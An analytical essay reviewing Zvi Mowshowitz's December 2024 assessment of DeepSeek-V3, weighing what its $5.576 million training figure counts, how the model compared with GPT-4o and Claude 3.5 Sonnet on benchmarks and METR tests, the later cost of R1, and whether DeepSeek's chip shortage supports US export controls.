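# Zvi Mowshowitz on what DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

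## The December 2024 post and the model it assessed

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to answer questions and write prose or code. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 26 December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million and reported test scores close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of that year. On 31 December, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published an assessment, *DeepSeek v3*, subtitled "The Six Million Dollar Model".

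Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter of long, frequent posts on AI. When a notable model comes out, he reads the technical paper, gathers what researchers and users have posted, quotes much of it with little filtering, and argues with it. Most of his evidence on V3 was therefore a few days old and came from individuals running their own tests.

The software developer Simon Willison describes DeepSeek as an AI lab from the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. It releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters, the numbers set during training, and run or alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic did not release the weights of GPT-4o and Sonnet. Mowshowitz thought V3 was clearly the best open model at the time, and his doubts were about how it compared with the closed ones.

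### How DeepSeek saved computing

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from text, which for V3 amounted to 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Post-training is much shorter and shapes how the model answers. DeepSeek post-trained V3 partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model was an unreleased version of R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

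DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, the graphics processors that companies use to train AI. They were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The final training run, which produced the released model, took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour).

The largest saving probably came from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. According to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, the model picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, meaning those used for any one token. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper from the company, Zhao,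 Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate that training takes about 250 billion arithmetic operations (FLOP) per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters.

A known weakness of this design is that if the model sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly adjusted each expert's chance of selection after each training step, lowering it if the expert had received too many tokens and raising it if it had received too few.

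DeepSeek cut costs in three other ways. As a language model writes, it stores data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. V3 compresses this data to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1. The compression lowers the cost of running the model more than the cost of training it. DeepSeek also did most of the multiplications in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Lower precision can spoil a training run, so the engineers kept the sensitive parts at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Finally, the engineers adapted the software to their own cluster. V3's experts are spread across many machines, and moving data between them took about as long as computing on it. The engineers therefore had the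 chips send one batch of data while computing on another, and they limited each token to at most four machines.

It seemed to Mowshowitz that DeepSeek had focused only on making a model as cheap as possible to train and run on one particular hardware setup, and had left other setups for other people to work out. He quoted a user who had run V3 on eight AMD chips at 17 tokens a second, a tenth of the speed the user thought it should reach.

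### Four claims

The post ranges widely, but its argument about cost and policy comes down to four claims.

1. DeepSeek's $5.576 million is a fair figure on its own terms. It is a rental cost: GPU-hours multiplied by the market price of renting one GPU for an hour. It leaves out capital cost (what it takes to buy and assemble the chips, network and buildings) and research compute (the experiments, failed runs and tests before the final training run).
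2. V3 is plausibly about as good as GPT-4o and is not as good as Claude Sonnet, whatever the benchmarks suggest.
3. A shortage of chips shaped V3 and forced DeepSeek to become efficient. Mowshowitz took this as an argument for strong export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
4. Cheap training makes AI harder to regulate, but governments should not give up on safety, transparency or liability. The difficulty is sharpest for laws with a compute threshold, an amount of training computing above which a model's developer has legal duties.

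The second claim needs settling first, because a low cost means little until one knows what quality it bought.

### V3 against GPT-4o and Sonnet

DeepSeek compared the models on 22 measures of English, Chinese, coding and mathematics, and reported that V3 beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 20 and the October 2024 version of Sonnet on 16. Taken at face value, those scores would mean that DeepSeek had overtaken Sonnet at about a fiftieth of the price, since V3 cost $0.28 per million output tokens and Sonnet cost $15.

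Mowshowitz did not accept this. He considers benchmarks good "negative selection", meaning that a model with bad scores is a bad model, but good scores do not establish that a model belongs in Sonnet's class. A low score on a standard test usually means the model is weak, while a high score can come from general ability or from training aimed at that sort of question. So he looked for tests that labs had little reason to train for.

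The result that counted most against V3 was its 22nd place on AidanBench, which measures whether a model can keep producing varied and coherent answers. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), which uses a task based on AidanBench's design, describes the procedure. The model answers the same question repeatedly. A second program measures how much each new answer differs from all the earlier ones, and a judge model grades its coherence. The run ends at the first answer that is too similar to an earlier one or too incoherent.

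Mowshowitz quoted a dispute about what the ranking meant. Aidan McLaughlin, who runs the benchmark, said that labs often train on mathematics, code and academic tests, which can raise scores only in those areas. Anthropic's small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also had good coding scores and a poor AidanBench score, so the pattern was not unique to DeepSeek. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator, blamed the test because it combines several qualities into one number and gives repetitive models low scores however well they follow instructions. But Teortaxes agreed that every DeepSeek model was very repetitive, and suspected weak post-training. Mowshowitz granted that V3 was presumably far better than 22nd place, but held that the deficit was real. He added that low variety might even raise scores on ordinary benchmarks, which have one right answer per question and so favor a model that always gives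 its safest answer.

A second private test is closer to everyday use. A user named Anton ran 10,000 short prompts with instructions such as avoiding certain words or ending in a certain format. V3 followed 51.7% of them, GPT-4o 52% and Sonnet 64.9%. DeepSeek had reported nearly equal scores for the three on IF-Eval, a public test of much the same skill. This contrast is the best illustration of Mowshowitz's rule, but it rests on one person's unpublished prompts, and a smaller Llama model scored 59% on them, above both V3 and GPT-4o.

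The other reports were mixed. Several users saw V3 fall into infinite repetition, which one of them had not seen in a top model since 2022. V3 matched GPT-4o and trailed Sonnet on Havard Ihle's private coding test. A programmer known as Taelin saw V3 succeed in one attempt at a task Sonnet had failed. After more use, Taelin decided that Sonnet was generally smarter, "but not by much", and that V3 was better than GPT-4o.

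The Decoder reported that an outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, later gave V3 80 points out of 100, in the same tier as Sonnet. The score does little to weaken Mowshowitz's argument that such tests miss part of what makes a model good. The firm's index consisted of four standard benchmarks, all of which also appear in some form in DeepSeek's own comparison, and Mowshowitz had not accused DeepSeek of misreporting its scores.

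More telling evidence appeared in February 2025, in METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tested V3 on 83 tasks in hacking, software engineering, AI research and self-replication, which a model must carry out step by step on a computer. It also had human experts do the tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model has a one-in-two chance of success. For V3 this was about half an hour of expert time. V3 did significantly better than GPT-4o, level with the June 2024 version of Sonnet and worse than the October version, which DeepSeek had compared it with. On a separate set of AI research problems, V3 did substantially worse than either version of Sonnet. METR's summary puts V3 very slightly ahead of GPT-4o on these problems, but its results section puts V3 behind.

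METR also checked whether V3 had memorised test questions. It tested V3 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, using the originals, paraphrases, and 18 questions that had never been published. V3 did about as well on the paraphrases as on the originals, and about 10% better on the unpublished questions. That last sample is small, but memorisation looks unlikely, and on this test V3 really was comparable to Sonnet. METR did find the weaknesses that users had described. V3 would try the same failed action many times, repeat its own phrases, and make simple arithmetic mistakes.

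METR, like Teortaxes, guessed that the cause was a lack of post-training. DeepSeek's figures fit that guess. Post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, less than 0.2%, though that count omits the work of building the reasoning model that V3 learned from.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *DeepSeek-V3* entry gives the model 132 points and ranks it fifth of 87 models at release. The entries for *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)*, *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* and *GPT-4o (May 2024)* show 133, 129 and 128. The index can't measure abilities that its benchmarks miss, and models with similar index scores can still differ widely on a single test. On SimpleBench, a test of conceptual reasoning, V3 scores 19% and Sonnet 41%.

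| Test | Source | V3 | GPT-4o | Sonnet (Oct. 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics (%) | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software engineering (%) | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 86.1 | 84.3 | 86.5 |
| Anton's 10,000 instructions (%) | Mowshowitz | 51.7 | 52 | 64.9 |
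| Capabilities Index (points) | Epoch AI | 132 | 128–129 | 133 |

Mowshowitz was right that V3 fell short of Sonnet, and right about where it did. He may have slightly underrated it against GPT-4o, since V3 scored higher on both METR's main test and Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's spending had produced a model near the front of the field at the end of 2024, though with some weaknesses that a standard benchmark table did not show. V3 now ranks 160th of the 248 models in Epoch's index, level with Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model.

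### January 2025

V3 impressed specialists but drew little attention from anyone else. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* attributes this to timing, because the leading developers had already moved to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, the first of four follow-up posts that month, Mowshowitz explained that DeepSeek had built R1 on V3. He ranked R1 slightly below o1 in quality, at roughly a thirtieth of the price per token, and thought that his December post had "stood up reasonably well so far".

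Over the following week the free DeepSeek app, which let people use R1 and read its chain of thought, climbed to the top of Apple's US App Store. On Monday 27 January technology shares fell sharply. Nvidia lost 17%, or close to $600 billion of market value, the largest drop ever for a US company, according to NBC DFW. Broadcom fell by more than 19% and the US-listed shares of the chipmaker TSMC by more than 15%, according to Fortune (2025). R1 was a smaller advance than the reaction implied, at least on the kind of work METR measures. In March, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found it only marginally better than V3.

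Mowshowitz's second follow-up, published on the day of the fall, dealt with the panic. He opened the third, *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, two days later with a plea for calm about the $5.5 million, because people were mistaking the computing cost of V3's training run for the full cost of creating R1. He returned to the same number in the fourth, later that month.

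## What the $5.576 million counts and what it leaves out

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3's pre-training took 2,664,000 GPU-hours. A second stage, which taught the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens, took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 GPU rents for $2 an hour, so the total of 2,788,000 GPU-hours comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so it didn't actually pay this rent.

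The price of $2 per GPU-hour is the less contentious part of this sum. Mowshowitz thought it was "if anything high". Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024 used a typical price of about $2 an hour for an H100, with a range of $1.50 to $3. At prices in that range, V3's run would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

### Whether the GPU-hours are believable

Outsiders can't audit the GPU-hours, but they can check whether the chips could have done the work in the reported time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the pre-training GPU-hours, that averages about 343 trillion operations per second on each chip.

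Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers as 989 trillion operations per second. V3 therefore needed about 35% of the peak, or 39% using the slightly higher operation count that Zhao and colleagues published for V3. Denain and Wu assume that H800s usually reach 15% to 35% in pre-training, so DeepSeek's efficiency would have been high but possible. For the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek mostly used, they give a peak about 50% higher, and V3 needed only 23% of that.

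So the claim is physically plausible, though not necessarily true. Dario Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, that outsiders can count an open-weight model's parameters but not the tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek used more text than it reported, the run took longer. Amodei heads Anthropic, a rival of DeepSeek, and so had reasons to doubt the number, but he took it at face value.

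### Four sums that people call the training cost

Much of the argument in January 2025 came from people using "training cost" to mean different things. The $5.576 million is the rental cost of the final training run. The term could also mean the cost of research compute before that run, the capital cost of the hardware, or everything the company spends. For DeepSeek, these figures range from millions of dollars to billions.

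DeepSeek said in its report that the figure covers only the "official training" of V3 and excludes the cost of earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change one part of a design to see what difference it makes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that labs typically try out ideas in thousands of small runs before they risk a large one. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was happy with the post-training of its model Tülu 3, and a table like DeepSeek's would count only one of them. He thought the pre-training experiments for V3 had probably used two to four times the computing that DeepSeek reported, which would be $11 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's price. This was an educated guess from how other labs work, since he had no inside knowledge of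 DeepSeek.

Better evidence on other labs became available in January 2026, when two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs behind the companies' released models made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The share at OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion.

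All three shares are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu estimated at between $5 million and $51 million. The OpenAI total rests partly on projections that the company showed investors before the year ended. Still, each of the three companies spent less than a quarter of its research computing budget on final runs. If the same shares held at DeepSeek, a final run of $5.576 million would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million in research and development computing. That is somewhat more than Lambert's multiple implies, as expected, because he counted only the experiments for pre-training.

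Estimates of capital cost are much larger. The best-known come from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. In its report *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the capital cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Amodei started from press reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips and estimated their price at around $1 billion. All of these estimates depend on a disputed count of chips, and they cover machines that had many uses besides training V3. DeepSeek shared the machines with its parent, High-Flyer, which used some for trading, and others were used to answer users' questions.

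Lambert suggested that DeepSeek spent about $500 million a year in total, and would have spent over $1 billion at American costs. He noted that the V3 report lists 139 technical authors, whose pay alone could easily exceed $10 million a year. The later disclosures make his estimate of total spending look reasonable, if perhaps a little high. Over periods of about a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million.

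Amodei went further and argued that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs. This is hard to accept, because he was comparing stocks of chips, and by his own guess the American companies had two to three times as many as DeepSeek. The gap in annual spending was wider. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, five to ten times Lambert's estimate of DeepSeek's total annual spending.

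| Meaning of "training cost" | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rental cost of V3's final run | $5.576 million | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Research compute: pre-training experiments for V3 | $11–22 million | Lambert's multiple at DeepSeek's price |
| Capital cost of DeepSeek's hardware | $1 billion (chips) to $1.6 billion (servers) | Amodei; Patel and colleagues |
| DeepSeek's total spending per year | $500 million to over $1 billion | Lambert |

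### How Mowshowitz's reading changed

In December Mowshowitz called the $5.5 million "fair, if you exclude non-compute costs, which is standard". That wording is too generous, because DeepSeek had excluded experiments, which run on GPUs, as well as non-compute costs such as salaries and data. A reader of the post would have concluded that $5.5 million paid for all the computing behind V3. Lambert estimates that it paid for between a fifth and a third of that computing.

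Mowshowitz did not correct this on 22 January, when he judged that the post had held up reasonably well. By 27 January, with Nvidia's shares falling, he was emphasizing that the full cost was orders of magnitude higher than the roughly $5.5 million he still believed DeepSeek had spent on the run itself. Two days later he correctly noted that the figure omits the computing that turned V3 into R1, hiring engineers, figuring out the methods, and assembling the data.

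Mowshowitz also argued that because DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, the "true compute cost" involves assembling the cluster, which cost far more than $5.5 million. The cluster did cost more, but the argument doesn't work as stated, because DeepSeek still had the cluster when V3 was finished. A market rent already includes part of the hardware's price, because the owner has to earn that price back.

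At the $30,000 market price Lambert used for an H100, 2,048 chips cost about $61 million. If a chip lasts four years, or 35,040 hours, each hour uses up $0.86 of its price. V3's 2,788,000 GPU-hours then account for $2.4 million, a little under 4% of what the chips cost. The other $3.2 million of the notional rent is left for networking, buildings, electricity and the owner's profit. Chips also sit idle some of the time. If they ran for only half the hours in those four years, V3's share of their price would double to $4.8 million, which is still less than the rent.

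One can do the same calculation with SemiAnalysis's larger sums. Servers at $1.6 billion and operations at $944 million come to about $2.5 billion, or roughly $51,000 for each of the around 50,000 chips that Patel and colleagues attributed to DeepSeek. If both sums cover four years of constant use, an hour on one chip costs $1.45 and V3's run costs $4 million. This estimate is very rough because the chips are of different types, and idle time would raise the hourly cost. But it suggests that the billions and the $5.576 million are compatible. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline "wrong" and compared it to presenting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. This is a good objection to the headlines, but not to DeepSeek's own calculation.

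Mowshowitz is partly right, because a newcomer who wants to repeat the run must first buy a cluster or find someone willing to rent one out. DeepSeek had also fitted its software closely to its own machines, so the same run on an ordinary rented cluster might have taken more hours. That would raise an imitator's cost by an unknown amount, though by far less than the full price of the cluster.

"Orders of magnitude" is also too strong if the question is what V3 cost. Adding research compute brings the total to tens of millions of dollars, perhaps more with a year or so of salaries. That is about one order of magnitude above $5.576 million. The difference reaches two or more only if the total includes all of DeepSeek's chips or the whole company, which also produced R1 and other models. Mowshowitz's January wording overcorrected for his December wording, which had made V3 sound too cheap.

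### Comparing V3 with American models

The popular comparison in January set the $6 million cost of a single DeepSeek training run against the budgets of American companies, which were spending billions. A fair comparison would use the cost of the final training run for both.

The final training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3's, and would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. The hours are roughly comparable because V3's H800s compute as fast as Llama's H100s. Most of the saving came from V3's design, because both models were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens but Llama needs about ten times as many operations for each one.

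OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 to 15 times as much as V3. The only first-hand evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cost is Amodei's statement that it was "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost four to nine times as much as V3.

A saving of that size sounds remarkable, but Amodei argued that it was roughly what anyone should have expected:

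1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls every year, as developers find better methods and chips improve. Amodei put the current rate at about fourfold a year. A paper from his team in 2020 had found 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone, and he thought progress had sped up since.
2. Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay. A model as good as Sonnet or GPT-4o should therefore have become three to four times cheaper by the time DeepSeek trained V3.
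3. V3 was not as good as those models. Amodei judged it worse by about a factor of two, meaning that an American lab could have matched it with half the computing it had spent on its own model. He considered this generous to DeepSeek.
4. Multiplying the two factors gives about eight. A V3 that cost an eighth as much as the American models would be exactly on trend.
5. Sonnet cost a few tens of millions, so V3's saving was probably no larger than eightfold, even if DeepSeek's figure is accurate. V3 was on trend at best.

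V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million to train, which is eight times V3's $5.576 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper and fell short of the trend.

The third step is the weak one. Without the factor of two, the trend predicts a model three to four times cheaper, so if V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, it was ahead of the trend. Going by the test results, the discount seems fair against Sonnet but too harsh against GPT-4o, which V3 slightly outperformed. Amodei himself said the fourfold rate was a guess, and he was writing as the head of a competitor in an essay that argued for export controls. Mowshowitz was largely inclined to agree with him. I think the safest reading is that V3 was close to the trend, though the numbers can't show whether it was ahead or behind.

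V3 looks much more impressive next to Llama. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, five months before V3. If training costs fall fourfold a year, they should fall by less than half in five months, but V3 used an eleventh of the GPU-hours. The gap probably owes as much to Llama as to DeepSeek, since Meta had chosen a dense design that was expensive for its quality. But most readers saw V3 compared with Llama because it was the leading open model with a published training cost.

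### What it cost to turn V3 into R1

None of these figures includes R1. In January 2025 Mowshowitz supposed that DeepSeek had spent a few million dollars more getting from V3 to R1, and Amodei thought the step was "probably very cheap". DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave no figure at the time. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, because the true amount of computing would reveal more GPUs than the company wanted to admit.

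DeepSeek released the figure for R1 in September 2025, when Nature published the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The expanded preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains the same accounting. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek first applied this to the pre-trained version of V3 to make a trial model, R1-Zero, using 512 H800s for about 198 hours. Generating example answers for the next stage took 5,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same 512 chips. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

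The $294,000 figure for R1, like the figure for V3, is the rental cost of the successful runs. It excludes the pre-training of V3, on which R1 is built, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds about $6 million for that. CTV News reported the $294,000 alongside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost much more than $100 million. That compares the last stage of training one model with the entire training of others, much the same confusion as in January.

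Mowshowitz's guess was roughly ten times too high for the runs DeepSeek counted, but it may have been about right for the whole project. If successful runs made up the same share of the computing as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole project would have cost $1.3 million to $3.1 million. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which ran on older A100 chips. It also leaves out two methods that failed, one that rewarded the model for each step of its reasoning and one that searched through a branching tree of possible solutions. Mowshowitz had praised the company in January for describing these failures.

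## Whether DeepSeek's shortage of chips supports export controls

In January 2025 many commentators took V3's low cost as proof that US export controls had failed, because a Chinese lab had built a strong model in spite of them. Mowshowitz had drawn the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's shortage of chips a month earlier. He spent only three sentences on it, and the argument needs four premises, some of which he left unstated:

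1. DeepSeek was short of computing.
2. US controls caused the shortage.
3. The shortage cost DeepSeek more than it gained from the efficiency it had to learn.
4. The US can keep the controls tight.

If all four are true, DeepSeek would have done even better without the controls, and strong controls will go on slowing Chinese labs.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

The most direct evidence of a shortage comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive. In a July 2024 interview, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, he said money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

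Liang also estimated that Chinese labs needed up to four times as much computing as the best foreign labs to get the same results. Commentators often cite this as a measure of the chip shortage. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats it as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s. Heim and Huang, in a guest essay for ChinaTalk, call it a fourfold disadvantage in computing. But Liang attributed the gap to methods, with a factor of two from model structure and training and another factor of two from less efficient use of data. His estimate therefore doesn't measure how much computing Chinese labs had. He also gave it five months before V3, when DeepSeek was working to close those gaps.

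The main objection to the first premise is that DeepSeek reportedly had a lot of hardware. The roughly 50,000 chips that Patel and colleagues attributed to it were from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. CSIS breaks the total down into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. V3's training run used 2,048 H800s, about a fifth of the H800s in that count. If the count is right, a lack of H800s can hardly have limited the run. Amodei concluded from the same count that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies.

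The count comes from anonymous industry sources, and even if it is correct, it makes DeepSeek's computing power look greater than it was, because an H20 does arithmetic at only about 15% of an H100's speed. The whole collection would equal roughly 24,500 H100s. If the major American companies had two to three times as many chips, as Amodei guessed, and most of theirs were H100s, they had more like four to six times as much computing power.

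Later evidence suggests that DeepSeek had even less computing power. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes leaked minutes of a 2026 meeting between Liang and investors. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. DeepSeek would then have had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before those two months, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier count unless most of the chips in that count served High-Flyer's trading business.

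Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and a founder who is raising money for chips has reason to stress the shortage. However, Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of the remarks. This makes it more likely that the remarks were at least partly genuine.

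The shortage was easier to see once DeepSeek had a popular product. After R1's release, DeepSeek's service suffered widespread outages and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of computing power was a much more likely cause. Heim and Huang say that AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their computing power to serve users, so a shortage can hurt a company badly without stopping any single training run. DeepSeek as a company was probably short of chips, but V3's training run is weak evidence of that.

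### Why the H800 was legal

The US first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule blocked only chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed of the links between chips. According to CSIS, officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, because they thought Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China.

To comply quickly with the export controls, Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100 chips to slow their links to other chips, and it made the H800 with minor changes to the H100. Both kept their full processing power and were legal to sell to China. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't close the loophole until October 2023. Over that year Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though some of that was for chips with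 little use in AI.

DeepSeek probably bought its H800s during that year. The controls therefore slowed the links between the chips that trained V3 but did not reduce their processing power. From October 2023, the controls also stopped DeepSeek from legally buying more H800s. The slow links shaped V3's design. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's methods are ideal for chips that exchange data slowly. One example is the rule that each token goes to at most four machines.

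Heim and Huang argue that chip controls work with a delay, because labs can keep using the chips they already have. In January 2025 Chinese labs were still running data centers from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building centers for hundreds of thousands. The controls would hurt most when the Chinese labs needed to expand or upgrade. This is a good reply to people who saw V3 as proof that the controls had failed, but it also counts against Mowshowitz, because it implies that V3 came too early to show whether the controls worked.

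The shortage could also have had causes other than the controls. Nvidia could not meet demand anywhere in the world, so DeepSeek would have had to compete for chips even in an open market. By 2026 money also limited DeepSeek. According to the minutes, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all of its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing.

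### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek better

The law professor Angela Zhang, whom CSIS quotes, argued that China's efficiency gains were a direct response to the restrictions and that the US had "inadvertently spurred its innovation." In a transcript of the investor meeting that The Low Down translated but could not authenticate, Liang similarly says that Chinese labs have a real advantage on cost because American labs don't have to save money and so never develop the skill.

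CSIS replies that every leading lab was already trying to become more efficient, and that High-Flyer was doing so before the controls existed. It adds that a talented team with more chips might have achieved much more. It also argues that because Nvidia was selling every chip it could get made, any chip it did not sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one.

Of these, the point about a talented team with more chips matters most for the third premise. A lab with 100,000 chips can still train on 2,048 of them, so extra chips can hurt it only by making its engineers less careful. Meta's choice of an expensive dense design for Llama 3.1 may be an example. But a careful lab can also use spare chips to find better methods. Heim and Huang suggest that DeepSeek needed a lot of computing to develop its efficient techniques by trial and error, and High-Flyer's early purchase of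 10,000 A100s supplied that computing. If so, DeepSeek's efficiency came partly from chips bought before the controls began.

No one can observe how DeepSeek would have done with the same staff and unlimited chips. Other companies are a poor substitute because they also differ in talent and aims. Amodei thought that the controls had little to do with DeepSeek's innovations, which he attributed to very talented engineers. His view conflicts with that of Mowshowitz, who also favored the controls but believed that scarcity had made DeepSeek more efficient. If Amodei is right, the shortage improved DeepSeek's methods less than Mowshowitz believed, but it may also have done less harm.

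A better objection to the third premise is that controls speed up China's own chip industry. According to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the controls had pushed Chinese AI companies toward domestic suppliers and that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei. Tom's Hardware places Huawei's new 950PR chip between the H100 and the H200 in performance. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by linking large numbers of them. One such system joins 384 processors but draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment.

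Mowshowitz answered in January 2025 that China was already building its own chips as fast as it could, so relaxing the controls would not slow it down. This is more convincing about the supply of Chinese chips than about demand for them. Huawei needs customers to buy its chips and adapt their software to them, and Chinese labs had little reason to do either while they could buy Nvidia's. Huang is probably right on this point, though he has an obvious interest in selling to China.

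But the controls also restrict Huawei. The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue* reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026 and would probably fall short of demand, because US rules limit its access to chipmaking equipment. The US can deny China that equipment whether or not it sells finished chips there. So Huawei's growth is a reason to doubt the controls on chips, but does not justify relaxing those on equipment.

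### Whether the controls can stay tight

The controls failed through smuggling as well as through the year of legal H800 sales. CSIS's industry sources said that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. Reporters from The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. To deceive inspectors, some smugglers took the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and copied them onto other machines. Chinese companies could also rent computing from foreign cloud providers, which the controls did not cover.

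Amodei replied that the controls were never meant to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that the most advanced AI would need millions, and that a $1 billion trade is easy to hide but a $100 billion one isn't. He also saw DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since a company that could get any chip it wanted would have bought only H100s.

Since then, the larger problem for the fourth premise has been the US government's changes of policy. Amodei and Mowshowitz both wanted tighter rules in January 2025, and Amodei asked for a ban on the H20. The government stopped H20 sales that April by requiring a license, then reversed itself in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department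 changed its licensing rules accordingly in January 2026.

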